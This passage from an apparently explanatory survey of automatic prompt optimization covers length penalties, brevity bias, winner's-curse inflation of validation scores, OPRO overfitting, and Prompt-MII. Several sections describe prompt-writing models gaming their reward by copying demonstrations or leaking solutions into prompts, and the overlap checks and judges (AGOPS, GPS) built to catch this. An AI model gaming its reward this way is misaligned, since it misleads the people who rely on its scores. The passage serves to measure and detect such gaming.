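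The size of λ matters once the scores differ. If a weak executor misapplies the nine-token rule to one of the five words, the rule scores 0.8 and the table scores 1. The rule then wins only if using 11 fewer tokens reduces its penalty by more than 0.2, which requires a λ above 0.018. But if λ is above about 0.085, the best choice is no instruction, since guessing one of 26 letters incurs no length penalty.

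CAPO's penalty per token is far below this range. If the longest starting prompt had 500 tokens, each token would lower a prompt's score by 0.01 percentage points, and the table's extra length would lower its score by only 0.11 points relative to the rule. A nine-token patch for a special case would lower the score by 0.09 points. With 300 examples, the most CAPO uses to score a prompt, correcting one example adds 0.33 points, which more than offsets the penalty for the patch. The penalty would exceed the gain only with more than about 1,100 examples.

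A fixed λ also differs from a two-part code, which counts an instruction's length only once. To match that, λ would have to be inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Otherwise, a long rule that is slightly more accurate than a short one may never score higher, even with unlimited data.

Zehle and colleagues tested their penalty by removing it on two tasks, with Llama-3.3-70B as executor. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the best prompts averaged 110 words with the penalty and 128 without it. On AG News, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic, the averages were 481 words with the penalty and 297 without it. The penalty therefore did not reliably shorten the final prompts, although Zehle and colleagues report that the average length of all candidates fell during the search. Without the penalty, accuracy was about one point higher on GSM8K and half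 a point higher on AG News, both within the variation between runs.

CAPO's prompts include worked examples by design, and they made up 66 per cent of the tokens on average. When Zehle and colleagues left the examples out, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.73 to 59.20 per cent. A length penalty of a few points does not remove text that adds 14 points to the score, so copied demonstrations can easily stay in the prompt.

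### A price on narrow rules

What is wrong with a table is that each entry applies to so few inputs, and its length is only a symptom of this. *TextReg*, the source of the term "rule narrowing", therefore defines a prompt's inefficiency as

inefficiency(p) = |p| · (1 − s̄(p))

where |p| is the number of tokens and s̄(p) is the average scope of the prompt's rules. A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, to the inputs of the task, including harder or differently worded ones. The paper's example is the task of counting objects in a list. One rule is to list every item before giving the count, which is relevant to every input. Another is to count tomatoes as vegetables and not as fruits, which matters only when the list contains tomatoes.

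In the second-letter task, the rule applies to every word, so its scope is 1 and its inefficiency would be zero even if it had 60 tokens. Each table entry applies to one word among many thousands, so the inefficiency of a five-entry table is almost its full 20 tokens. The measure therefore does not favor a short table over a long rule.

Inefficiency does not measure truth. PE2's false rule for base-8 addition also has an inefficiency of zero, because it applies to every sum. Average scope can also hide a narrow rule. A ten-token rule with a scope near zero has an inefficiency of about 10. Adding the five-token sentence "Think about this carefully.", which is relevant to everything, raises the average scope to about one half and lowers the inefficiency to about 7.5, although the prompt is now longer and no better.

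Nobody has to calculate these values to use the method, because scope never receives a number. *TextReg* presents the training error plus λ times the inefficiency as an ideal, and approximates it in three stages:

1. Filter the critiques. A language model sorts each critique of the prompt into general corrections, case patches and matters of style, and discards the last two. It also consults a list that counts how often each rule has come up before, since a recurring rule is more likely to be general.
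2. Check the last edit. The program counts tokens, and a language model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If the prompt has grown by more than 20 per cent, the method adds a written request to compress it. If the rules have become narrower, it adds a request to generalize them.
3. Rewrite the prompt. A language model carries out the corrections and these requests together. If a correction and a request cannot be reconciled, the correction takes priority.

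In practice, TextReg is therefore a written request to simplify that depends on what changed in the last edit.

The experiments used two kinds of logic puzzle, one about deducing the order of objects and the other about tracking objects as people swap them. The researchers optimized prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also optimized prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two related sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. During optimization, Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompts while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the critiques and revisions. Four other small models then followed the finished prompts. The scores are averages over four searches with different random seeds.

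The comparison included a fixed prompt to think step by step and two other optimizers. TextGrad revises a prompt from written critiques, and REVOLVE also takes into account how the answers changed over earlier rounds. These are the accuracies on five-object tracking, in per cent:

| Test model | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 42.0 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
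| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 54.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, TextReg gained ten points over TextGrad but less than four over REVOLVE. Across all 24 combinations of model and test set, it scored highest in 18 and tied for highest in two. With Qwen2-7B, it scored below REVOLVE on seven-object tracking (39.1 against 40.2). With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored below TextGrad on seven-object tracking (92.2 against 92.8) and below the fixed prompt on SVAMP (88.5 against 90.4) and MultiArith (94.7 against 97.0). With the other three models, all four methods were within two points of each other on the arithmetic sets, so the evidence for TextReg comes mainly from the puzzles.

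On new three-object puzzles, TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad on average, as one would expect if it had discarded patches that help only with the original kind of puzzle. In the ablation, removing any one of the three stages lowered average accuracy on the harder puzzles for all four test models. Removing the second stage, which checks edits, also raised accuracy on three-object puzzles from 88.8 to 90.1 per cent, so the check slightly lowers accuracy on those puzzles while improving it on harder ones.

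A further experiment compared TextReg with simpler alternatives. One was TextGrad with CAPO's length penalty. Another gave TextGrad eight drafts at each step and had a model choose among them without regard to length. DLPO is an optimizer whose instructions always include a request to simplify. The accuracies are averages over the four test models, in per cent:

| Method | Deduction, 5 objects | Deduction, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
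|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextGrad with length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| TextGrad with eight drafts | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| DLPO | 54.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 | 61.3 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

The length penalty improved results on five-object deduction but added less than a point on either tracking task. TextGrad with eight drafts did at least as well as the length-penalized version on every task and came within two points of TextReg on three of the four. TextReg makes about twice as many model calls as ordinary TextGrad, so part of its advantage over TextGrad may come from the extra calls.

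Length does not seem to explain the rest of the difference in scores. Over 12 revisions, the puzzle prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 with TextGrad, 160 with TextReg and 131 with REVOLVE. REVOLVE's prompts were the shortest, but they scored 43.9 per cent on seven-object puzzles, compared with 47.0 per cent for TextReg's. TextReg's higher score could come from broader rules, but no one measured the scope of the rules in the final prompts.

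### Compact descriptions of code

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, used a numerical penalty to obtain short descriptions of computer code. One model describes a source file in words. A second model sees the description, the surrounding project and a list of names that the file must define, but not the file itself, and writes the file again. The share of the original tests that the new file passes is the description's fidelity. An optimizer then looks for the best prompt to give the first model, maximizing

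J = mean fidelity − λ · (mean words in the descriptions / 300)

with λ = 0.1. A description of 300 words therefore loses 0.1. If a file has 20 tests, omitting a detail that one of them needs lowers fidelity by 0.05, so the omission raises the score only if it saves more than 150 words.

The optimizer worked with three files, and Arman and Molybog kept two others for testing. It first reached a fidelity of 1.0 on the three files, then shortened the descriptions without lowering fidelity. On the two held-out files, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0, and the descriptions used fewer words than those produced by the original prompt. Arman and Molybog call this a proof of concept, since two files are too few to show how well the result generalizes.

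The length penalty applied only to the descriptions. The optimizer made the prompt that requests them about three times as long by adding demands for exact imports, constants, default values and error conditions. These demands matched faults that Arman and Molybog had found by hand in earlier descriptions, so the extra length was useful.

They also tested whether length itself does harm, using a task in which a model had to look up five settings in a description. A 38-word and a 664-word description with the same facts both led to the right answer every time, even with a small model. In a harder version with 28 similarly named settings, the long description at first failed completely. It had paraphrased the names of the settings instead of giving them exactly. With the exact names, it did as well as the short one, so the failure came from missing information rather than length.

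The descriptions helped coding agents, which are models that edit software by themselves, repair files they could not see. On 11 files, agents given only a report of the problem passed an average of 8 per cent of the tests. Descriptions from the original prompt raised this to 21 per cent, and descriptions from the optimized prompt raised it to 71 per cent.

The benefit did not carry over to ordinary repairs, in which the agent can read the file. In the largest comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks from the problem report alone and 29 with an added description of about 80 words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a set of 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine without a description, eight with a short one and four with a full one. Arman and Molybog suggest that a full description of a readable file encourages the agent to rewrite the file instead of making a small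 repair. A high score for rebuilding a file therefore did not predict whether its description, full or shortened, would help with ordinary repairs.

### What a shorter text can lose

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that many optimizers already shorten prompts too much. They call this "brevity bias", a tendency toward short, general prompts that leave out useful knowledge of the task. Their evidence comes from Gao and colleagues (2025), who optimized prompts for writing software tests. The optimizers kept returning to almost the same instruction, to create tests that make sure the code behaves as expected. This instruction applies to any program but contains no detail about how to test a particular one.

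Zhang and colleagues report a case from AppWorld's simulated apps, in which a model kept notes on its tasks and rewrote all the notes after each task. At one point the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, lower than the 63.7 per cent without any notes. This single case shows that careless rewriting can destroy useful detail, though a carefully written text of 122 tokens might have done better.

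By the same numbers, even a small length penalty could have caused the loss. The long notes raised accuracy by three points over having no notes, or about 0.16 points per 1,000 tokens. Under any penalty above that rate, having no notes would have scored better. If the longest starting prompt were 500 tokens, CAPO's penalty would be ten points per 1,000 tokens, about 60 times as high.

Zhang and colleagues propose ACE as a remedy. It stores notes, such as a strategy or a common mistake, as separate items. It adds and updates items individually and removes near-duplicates, so no single rewrite can erase the rest. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA, which they criticize for favouring brevity, reached 46.4. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7 to 78.3 per cent and GEPA raised it to 73.5. ACE also collects its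 lessons differently from GEPA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The long prompt from *SAGE* did poorly on the same task, so a long prompt can evidently help or hurt, depending on what it contains.

Some of the disagreement is about the type of task. Zhang and colleagues concede that questions in HotpotQA often need only a concise instruction on how to find and combine evidence, and that a puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only one rule. They expect long notes to help where a task requires specialist knowledge or complicated tools. The papers that penalize length also leave room for detail. TextReg lets a necessary correction lengthen the prompt, and λ in the documentation study is small enough that most useful details improve the score by more than the length penalty reduces it.

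*RIZZ* (2026) adopts ACE's lesson that notes should be better organized, not just shorter. It keeps separate notes for different kinds of task and makes a rule general only if evidence from several kinds supports it. A narrow rule therefore need not take up space in prompts for tasks it does not apply to. This seems better than a uniform penalty per token, since a rule about tomatoes may be both true and useful in a task about vegetables.

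Zhang and colleagues also address the cost of long prompts. Providers can store the processed form of text that many requests share, which cut the cost of ACE's input tokens by 82.6 per cent in a test with GPT-5.1. This weakens the financial case for a length penalty, but a long prompt is still just as likely to fit accidental features of its examples.

### Short texts that state no rule

A length penalty can also favour a short text that explains nothing, such as GPT-3's phrase for the passive task, "The friend wrote the following output:". A correct description of the passive would be longer, so if it scored no higher, any λ above zero would favour GPT-3's phrase.

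A penalty based on token count can favor unreadable text. If four unrelated tokens happened to make an executor write the second letter of each word, they would score better than the nine-token rule under any such penalty. If length is instead measured in bits under a language model's code, four tokens picked at random take at least 62 bits on average, while the rule takes about 25 under the earlier assumption. A penalty in bits therefore discourages gibberish, but it discourages GPT-3's phrase much less, because the phrase is ordinary English and takes few bits to encode.

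## Scoring on inputs the instruction has not seen

A test on new inputs does not depend on an instruction's length or wording, only on the answers that the executor gives with it. Candidate C, the table of five words, has no answer for "planet" whether its text takes 300 bits or 30. How much such a test can detect depends on where its inputs come from. The table lists four sources, from the weakest to the strongest:

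| Test inputs | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations | Rules that contradict the demonstrations | Lookup tables, patches, accidental rules |
| A validation set reused for selection | Tables that list only the demonstrations | Patches for validation items, lucky candidates |
| Fresh inputs from the same source | Lookup tables, lucky candidates, patches that are often wrong | Rare errors, false rules that hold throughout the source |
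| Inputs changed in form, difficulty or range | False rules that depend on an accident of the source | False rules that the change does not affect |

Candidates A, B and C all score 100 per cent on the demonstrations. C scores lower on a separate validation set, as long as the optimizer uses that set only for scoring. If the writing model is also given the mistakes on validation items, it can add those items' answers to the table. In a diagnostic experiment on this kind of exposure, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports accuracy of 95.3 per cent when the optimizer had access to the test items and 73.4 per cent when it did not.

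Fresh inputs play no part in writing or selecting the instruction, so testing on them also exposes rules that fit a few examples by accident. *BayesPO* reports two such cases. For the second-letter task, a prompt from APE had drifted towards asking for the penultimate letter, which is always the second letter of a three-letter word but rarely matches it in longer words. The prompt scored 10 per cent on the test. On a task of picking the animals out of a list, BayesPO's own search added an overly specific length constraint that probably suited its six examples. The quantity that the search minimizes fell from 324 to 147, but test accuracy also fell, from 81 to 49 per cent.

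If every word in the source had three letters, the penultimate-letter rule would pass any number of fresh tests. Detecting the error would require longer words, just as detecting the error in PE2's base-8 formula requires sums without a carry. The harder puzzles in the *TextReg* experiments serve the same purpose. The inputs must change in a way that makes the false rule give wrong answers, and writing the words in capitals would not do this for a rule about the penultimate letter. Accuracy on changed inputs can also fall because of the executor, which may misspell a twenty-letter word even with a correct rule. Running a correct human-written instruction on the same inputs shows how much of the loss is due to the executor.

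### The expected score of a lookup table

Let c be the share of test inputs that a table lists, and g the executor's accuracy on the rest. If the executor copies every listed answer correctly, the table's expected score is

c + (1 − c)g

Suppose 10 of 100 test words are in the table. If the executor guesses a letter at random for the other 90, the expected score is 0.1 + 0.9/26, or about 13 per cent. If it works out the second-letter rule from the entries and applies it correctly 80 per cent of the time, the expected score is 82 per cent with the same table. Removing the listed words from the test makes c zero, so the score equals g, the accuracy on new inputs.

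When a task has few possible inputs, c can be large even if the examples used to write the instruction and those used to test it are drawn separately. In the digit-name length task, twenty random draws from the ten digits miss any given digit with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, so a table of the drawn digits covers 88 per cent of test inputs on average. The answer is always 3, 4 or 5, so if guesses for the missing digits are right a third of the time, the table scores about 92 per cent.

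The remedy is to divide the inputs before drawing any examples, as Honovich and colleagues did with the animals in their size-comparison task. With only ten digits, this leaves few inputs to test. If two digits are set aside for testing, an executor that guesses gets both right one time in nine.

Duplicated test items have the same effect in large domains. Suppose an instruction states a rule that is right on 80 per cent of inputs, and an optimizer appends the training items with their answers. If 30 per cent of the test items duplicate training items, the score rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86 per cent. Removing the duplicates eliminates the six extra points. Exact matching can miss some duplicates, because a training question with one name changed can have the same answer.

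### Errors too rare for the test

A special-case patch can be wrong on so few inputs that a fresh test set contains none of them. If a patch is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the chance that a set of 100 fresh inputs contains none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Reducing this chance below 5 per cent takes 149 inputs. The number needed is about three divided by the error rate, so a patch that is wrong on 0.2 per cent of inputs requires about 1,500.

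Even then, the test is only likely to contain one error, and the total score may hide it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimized prompt for deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US evidence law raised the number of right answers from 35 to 36 out of 49. Seven answers had become right and six had become wrong. Some of these changes may be random, since the same prompt can give different answers when run again, but comparing answers item by item at least shows which ones to check.

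Testing a patch directly takes far fewer inputs. If a clause is wrong on half of the inputs it applies to, testing it on five of them has a 97 per cent chance of revealing an error.

### How selection inflates a score

Reusing a validation set can inflate scores even when no answer from it enters the instruction. Suppose an optimizer has 32 candidates that are each right on 70 per cent of all inputs, with independent errors. On 20 validation items, a candidate gets 14 right on average, but the highest scorer of the 32 averages 17.9, or about 90 per cent. With 200 items, the highest scorer averages about 77 per cent. Its accuracy on new inputs is 70 per cent in both cases.

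Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it requires no training, only a comparison of several alternatives on the same labelled data. Real candidates are often rewrites of one instruction and tend to get the same items right, so the effect is smaller than in the example.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw four failures and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current instruction on a selection set that stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items.

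In the main study, which was planned in writing before the first run, the failures shown to the writing model came from a pool separate from the selection items, so the model could not copy those items' answers. With 16 selection items, the final selection score was still 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

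Such a loop can make the instruction worse while its measured scores improve. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by five points and the measurement has a standard error of five points, the rewrite will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and the apparent gain in those cases will average 2.6 points.

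Hu and Tang found the same inflation in the validation scores of GEPA. These are its gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points, when it selected on 16 validation items:

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

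With 256 validation items, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most three points. GEPA's held-out gains did not increase, even with a larger search budget, so the larger validation set made the score more accurate but did not lead to a better prompt. For the optimizer MIPROv2 on TREC, the larger set made the score more accurate and also led to a better prompt, with the held-out gain rising from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

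Hu and Tang tried several rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite, including one that selects a rewrite on half of the items and confirms it on the other half. None reliably improved the final instruction. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

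The difference between validation and test was smaller in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. Its 17 revised prompts gained 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items, even though the optimizer used the validation items both for feedback and to select prompts.

Selecting prompts on few examples can also produce worse results than not searching at all. In the tests for *MAGE*, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent with 30 training examples, against 62.4 per cent for its starting prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, selection on the few available examples had a 27 per cent chance of lowering accuracy by about 13 per cent relative to an average prompt. This held for both cross-validation, which tests on each part of the sample in turn, and description length.

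### OPRO's training and test scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which had no validation set by default. The paper instead compares training and test accuracy on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. OPRO selected instructions on 20 per cent of each task's questions and kept the rest for the test. The executors were two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison.

Training accuracy was often 5 to 20 per cent higher than test accuracy. The average difference was 8.5 points across both executors and all the tasks in the paper's main comparison. The training questions were probably a little easier, because "Let's think step by step", which no search had selected, also scored 2.4 points higher on them. If so, the search accounts for about six of the 8.5 points.

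The two causes are easy to confuse on a single task. With OPRO's instruction, text-bison scored 78.4 per cent on the training questions for causal judgement and 58.0 per cent on the test questions. It had the same two scores with an empty prompt. The 20-point difference therefore came from how the questions were divided, and the search had improved neither score.

The object-tracking puzzle with seven objects is a clearer case of overfitting. OPRO's instruction for PaLM 2-L begins "Claire has the blue ball" and says which balls two other people have. Compared with an empty prompt, it raised training accuracy from 14.0 to 32.0 per cent but lowered test accuracy from 23.5 to 16.5 per cent, close to chance. The instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 61.5 per cent on the same test.

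The OPRO researchers defended their choice with two experiments that split the data equally into training, validation and test sets. Validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. They argue that overfitting does less harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because the one with the best training score is still a good choice. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) reports a similar result for a different optimizer on two tasks. Training accuracy was no higher than validation accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.45 to 0.55. This gives some support for using training scores to choose an instruction, although with a correlation of that size many choices could still be wrong. It does not justify reporting the chosen instruction's training score as its accuracy.

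### Training a model to write for unseen examples

*Prompt-MII* uses scores on unseen examples earlier, to train the model that writes the instructions. The training covers text classification and works as follows:

1. The writer, a model with seven or eight billion parameters, reads labelled examples from one dataset and writes five alternative instructions.
2. A frozen copy of the original model follows each instruction on 20 other examples from the same dataset.
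3. The reward is the macro-F1 score on these 20 examples. For each label, F1 combines the share of its uses that were right with the share of its cases that the executor found. Macro-F1 is the average over all labels, so rare ones count as much as common ones.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce instructions like those with above-average rewards.

A table that only lists the writer's examples would score poorly in step 2, because the executor has to label different examples. The writer also cannot rely on wording that happens to work on one dataset, because the training covers thousands.

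The researchers collected 3,811 public datasets, used 3,430 for training and tested the writer on 90 of the remaining 381. For each test dataset, the writer saw between 5 and 100 demonstrations and wrote one instruction, with no search. The executor then labelled 200 test examples. For comparison, it also labelled them by in-context learning from the same demonstrations. Every prompt listed the permitted labels, and this list alone led to a macro-F1 of 0.253 with Llama and 0.303 with Qwen. The other averages were as follows, with prompt lengths in tokens in brackets:

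| Executor | Demonstrations | In-context learning | Untrained writer | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.347 (2,451) | 0.316 (709) | 0.388 (873) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.406 (5,177) | 0.343 (709) | 0.433 (901) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0.430 (11,531) | 0.336 (715) | 0.405 (956) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.363 (2,597) | 0.369 (1,541) | 0.409 (1,523) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 0.431 (5,390) | 0.383 (1,574) | 0.441 (1,807) |
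| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.482 (12,027) | 0.371 (1,609) | 0.424 (1,737) |

With Llama, an instruction written from 20 demonstrations did as well as 100 demonstrations in the prompt and was almost 13 times shorter. With Qwen, no trained instruction matched 100 demonstrations. Instructions written from up to 20 demonstrations did better than the same demonstrations in the prompt, but those written from 50 or 100 did worse, so the writer, which had trained on at most 50 examples at a time, did not make good use of long lists.

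The trained Llama writer also did better than an untrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters, whose best average was 0.381. But an untrained Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reached 0.465 from 100 demonstrations, which is higher than the small trained writer's best score.

Prompt-MII also scored far higher than APE and GEPA, which reached between 0.278 and 0.358. This comparison is less informative than it looks because GEPA had a budget of only 150 evaluations. It set aside two thirds of the demonstrations for validation, so with 100 demonstrations it could score only about two prompts on the full validation set.

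Part of what the writer learned was specific to its executor. When Llama followed instructions from the writer trained with Qwen, it scored between 0.311 and 0.358, about the same as with its own untrained writer. A high score on unseen datasets therefore does not mean the instructions are clearer in general.

The evaluation has two small weaknesses as a held-out test. The researchers chose between two templates for requesting an instruction using the untrained writer's scores from the main results, so they apparently chose on the evaluation datasets. With only two options, this probably inflated the scores only slightly. They also found that 70 of the 19,800 test examples, or 0.35 per cent, were identical to training examples. By the lookup-table formula, memorizing these could add at most about a third of a percentage point to accuracy. However, they seem to have compared the training datasets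 with the test datasets, which would not reveal repeats between a test dataset's own demonstrations and its 200 test examples.

The printed instructions contain pieces of the demonstrations, even though the template for Llama specifies an instruction without the examples. One task is to say whether a sentence with a blank concerns religion, profession, gender or race. The instruction links "grandfather" to gender, "prisoners" to profession and "Iranian" to race. These words and their correct labels come from the five demonstrations. The instruction also copies the phrase "BLANK in his personal affects", including the misspelling of "effects".

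The same instruction also states general clues, such as family relationships for gender and nationalities for race. It scored 0.930, compared with 0.270 for the five demonstrations alone. The copied words mostly illustrate rules, so the instruction contains example leakage but is not a lookup table.

An instruction for sorting Reddit posts has a clearer special case. It gives "prestige" as a clue for one label, apparently because the word occurs in a demonstration about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. The instruction scored 0.829, compared with 0.026 for the demonstrations alone. That second score was easy to beat. Always choosing the most common of the four labels would have scored at least 0.1, so the executor must have misused the demonstrations in some basic way. These printed cases do not show how often the writer copies, but they do show that rewarding it for performance on unseen examples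 does not prevent copying.

### Copied demonstrations pass every check

A reward scored on unseen examples penalizes lookup tables, which do not help with those examples. It can still favour copied demonstrations, because they do help. In Prompt-MII, the in-context learning prompts contain only demonstrations and the permitted labels, with no written rule. Using 100 demonstrations raised Qwen's score on unseen inputs from 0.303 to 0.482, higher than its score with any instruction from the trained writer.

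One of OPRO's instructions for text-bison, written for a task of evaluating logical expressions, has the same effect on a smaller scale. The whole instruction is "Not (not False) and not not False is False", a single solved case that OPRO either copied or made up. It raised accuracy on the test questions to 87.0 per cent, from 68.5 per cent with an empty prompt.

Changing the inputs does not reliably detect copies either. Fan and colleagues found that a dozen labelled film reviews were enough for the model to classify most product reviews correctly. Similarly, if an executor can infer the second-letter rule from candidate B, it can apply the rule to longer words, capitalized words and invented ones. A larger test set would only measure its accuracy more precisely.

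## Detecting copied text directly

A test score cannot distinguish candidate B from a stated rule, but B's pairs appear in the text of the instruction, so a program can search for them. Most automatic checks of this kind come from systems that write a new prompt for each question, where the answer to that question can leak into the prompt. A whole-task instruction has to work for every input, and demonstrations leak into it instead, so a check built for one kind of text may not work on the other.

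### Counting shared characters

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) introduced AGOPS, a system for questions that lack necessary details. AGOPS searches for a single guideline, used for the whole task, on what users should specify. To score a guideline, it gives a writer model the guideline, an incomplete question and the reference answer, and the writer produces a complete prompt for that question. A second model, the solver, sees only this prompt. The reference answer stands in for what a real user would know, such as a patient's allergies, but the writer could copy the answer into the prompt.

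AGOPS therefore measures how much of the answer's own wording reappears in the prompt:

λ = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

Here P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the reference answer and the original question. Removing Q lets the writer repeat the question freely.

Suppose the question is "How many apples are left?" and the reference answer is "12 - 5 = 7 apples". With spaces, the answer has 17 characters and therefore 12 sequences of six. Two of them also occur in the question, because of the word "apples", which leaves ten. The writer could add any of these sentences to the question:

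| Added sentence | Shared sequences | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tom had 12 apples and ate 5. | 0 | 0 |
| Compute 12 - 5 = ? | 4 | 0.4 |
| Note that 12 - 5 = 7 apples. | 10 | 1 |
| Take five from twelve, and seven remain. | 0 | 0 |
| The answer is 7. | 0 | 0 |

AGOPS uses the measure for rejection sampling. The writer produces up to eight prompts for a question, and AGOPS discards those with a λ above a threshold. If none remain, the solver gets the original incomplete question, so a guideline that encourages copying tends to score badly. Richter and colleagues set the threshold for each task so that about 99 per cent of its well-specified prompts would pass. The sentence "Compute 12 - 5 = ?" would pass their threshold for school mathematics but not the one for programming.

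The last sentence in the table gives the answer away with a λ of zero. To catch such cases, AGOPS also rejects prompts with typical answer phrases, such as "The final answer is" or "The best option is" followed by an answer. The rejection rates, in per cent, are for prompts written before any guideline had evolved:

| Task | Threshold | Rejected for overlap | Rejected for overlap or answer phrases |
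|---|---|---|---|
| University and school mathematics | 0.30 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| School word problems | 0.45 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Medical questions | 0.40 | 6.7 | 18.0 |
| Programming | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

When Richter and colleagues ran the search without these checks, the prompts became more similar to the reference answers, even though the writer's early prompts had been acceptable. The search produced a guideline for programming that required the writer to state the key steps of the reference program, including loop bounds, comparison operators and the starting values of indices. The checks reduced verbatim copying and made it harder for another model to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt.

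However, a guideline for programming from the constrained search calls for the "exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer", including loops and early returns. An English description of a loop shares few six-character sequences with the code, so it can pass the check for copied text. Prompts written with AGOPS guidelines led to correct programs for 87.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 77.0 per cent for the benchmark's own full descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in those descriptions. In one problem, the function has to return "None" for an empty string, which nobody could guess from the description. This explanation is plausible, but a prompt that describes the algorithm also gives the solver part of the solution, and the score does not separate the two effects.

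Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss paraphrases, such as "seven remain", and hints that narrow the range of possible answers. The checks also leave a gap if the aim is to keep examples out of the whole-task text. The constrained guideline describes a function called word_len, apparently from a training problem, which splits a string at the spaces and checks whether the first word has an even length. The overlap check didn't prevent this because AGOPS compares each one-question prompt with its own answer, not the guideline with the training data.

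The formula needs adapting for the second-letter task because a one-letter answer contains no six-character sequence. One could instead compare the instruction with the written pairs, such as "cat → a". The five pairs contain 19 six-character sequences. Candidate B repeats all 19, candidate A repeats none, and candidate C repeats only one, the word "bridge". C's overlap is therefore about 0.05, far below any of the AGOPS thresholds, although C contains every answer. To find a reworded table, a program would have to search for each input with its output nearby.

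*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* checks whole-task prompts for overlapping eight-word sequences. It found no overlap in 16 of 19 final prompts, two of which the optimizer had never edited. This check is suitable for finding long copied questions, but it could miss a whole table of pairs such as "cat → a", because each pair is shorter than eight words.

### Asking a judge

A language model can recognize a paraphrase that shares no characters with the answer. *GPS* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) used one as a judge while training a model to write a separate prompt for each input. Training rewards the prompt writer when an executor answers correctly. The writer never sees the reference answer, but it can solve the question itself and put its solution in the prompt for the executor to repeat.

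The judge reads the prompt and returns 1 if the prompt contains the solution and 0 otherwise. A 1 deducts one point from the writer's reward. The judge doesn't receive the reference answer, so it has to recognize a solution from the prompt alone.

The fixed one-point deduction fully offsets the gain from a leak in mathematics, where a correct answer earns one point, but only half of it in programming, where a function that passes all the tests earns two. A writer that puts a working function in the prompt still gains a point after the deduction, while a writer gains none from a prompt that doesn't leak a solution if the resulting program fails.

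As an alternative to the judge, Batorski and Swoboda have the executor apply each prompt, with a set probability, to randomly chosen inputs from the same task instead of the one it was written for. The answer to one arithmetic problem doesn't help with the others, so this works like a held-out test. At a probability of 0.1, most prompts are still scored on their own input, but the pseudocode sums the rewards over the substitute inputs, which gives the rare swaps more weight. Copied demonstrations would still pass, as they would in other held-out tests.

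The effects varied by task. In this table, SARI rates a simplified sentence by the words it adds, deletes and keeps, and ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's word sequence appears in the output. The last column is for a writer that produced one prompt for the whole task without seeing individual inputs.

| Task | Judge | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 | One prompt per task |
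|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence (accuracy) | 64.2 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| Simplification (SARI) | 52.1 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 44.1 |
| Summarization (ROUGE-L) | 34.1 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 33.1 |

On school mathematics, accuracy was 87.6 per cent with swapping at 0.1 and 84.5 per cent with the judge. Neither method is clearly better overall.

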